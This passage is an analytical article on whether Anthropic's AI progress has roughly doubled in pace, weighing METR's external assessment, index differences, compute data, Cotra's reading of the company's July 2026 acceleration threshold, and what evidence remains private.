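Catching up may also explain part of the difference. Before October 2025, models from OpenAI often led the public index. A company that starts behind and then takes the lead must improve faster than the leaders did, so its series can bend more sharply than the frontier of the whole field. If so, 1.9 would fairly describe Anthropic's acceleration but overstate how much AI progress in general had sped up.

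The two indexes also weight skills differently. Todd suggests that Anthropic's index puts more weight on coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's puts more on mathematics. Claude models are usually strong at coding, so a year of rapid progress in coding would raise Anthropic's index more than Epoch AI's.

Todd's revenue figures show how total growth can accelerate even if no company grows faster than before. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Total revenue across frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. The overall growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total grows. A capability frontier can also accelerate when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

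### What caused the faster pace?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal compute data, which outsiders can't access. Its conclusion largely answers the question that the public data on Mythos Preview left open, but it applies to the pace over the whole year, so a large increase in compute could still have produced part of the jump in April.

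Lorica also reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about four-fifths of the present speed-up, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. This fits with what Anthropic said in April. Human researchers could have made the advances behind Mythos Preview, and AI could have been mostly responsible for sustaining the faster pace months later. If so, the test found a break before AI, the cause Anthropic was worried about, had become the main cause of the speed-up.

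The result surprised some of the people best placed to predict it. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year. This makes it less likely that METR found an acceleration because it expected one. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5× in its system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier.

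### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

A few days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra argues that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

Her argument relies on the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026, which sets two conditions:

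- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating AI research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The wording matters because the estimates are so close to a doubling. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). That would fall short of a doubling under Anthropic's April reasoning, which counted only the acceleration caused by AI. The July wording requires the total pace to double and AI to be a plausible cause. A total of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, is indistinguishable from 2, and METR's estimate of 80% easily makes AI a plausible cause.

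The word "expects" makes the condition even easier to meet. If AI's contribution is growing, Anthropic could expect a doubled pace before one appears in its scores. Given this wording, Cotra's reading is reasonable, though a strict reader could still want the lower end of the interval to be above 2, or give more weight to the 1.4 estimate for all developers.

Cotra also estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double the overall pace of progress. Better methods are only one source of progress, so researchers would have to find them two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes a larger speedup, perhaps 10×. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12×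 from internal models.

That match is suggestive, but it depends on e, the same uncertain number at issue in the April dispute. If e is 0.5, a 12× uplift would speed up overall progress by 2.2× to 2.6×, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. With the lower value implied by Anthropic's April estimate, the same uplift would speed it up by only about 1.6×. The same staff survey can therefore put the company above or below its threshold, depending on the value of e.

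Most of the remaining evidence is internal:

| Claim | What the public can see | What only Anthropic and its reviewers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview beat the old trend | AECI scores and a chart | Results on the internal benchmarks |
| The pace has roughly doubled | A slope ratio of 1.9, or 1.4 with all developers | Redacted evidence beyond the index |
| Compute does not explain it | METR's conclusion | Training compute for each model |
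| AI accounts for about 80% | METR's tentative estimate | The reasons for the estimate |

Seeing the hidden evidence wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to weigh it. As Lorica notes, METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it relied partly on data the company supplied. METR accepted no payment for the work apart from free use of Claude, and it had the right to disclose when a conclusion depended on redacted material. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary, which would let people outside both organisations judge the evidence.
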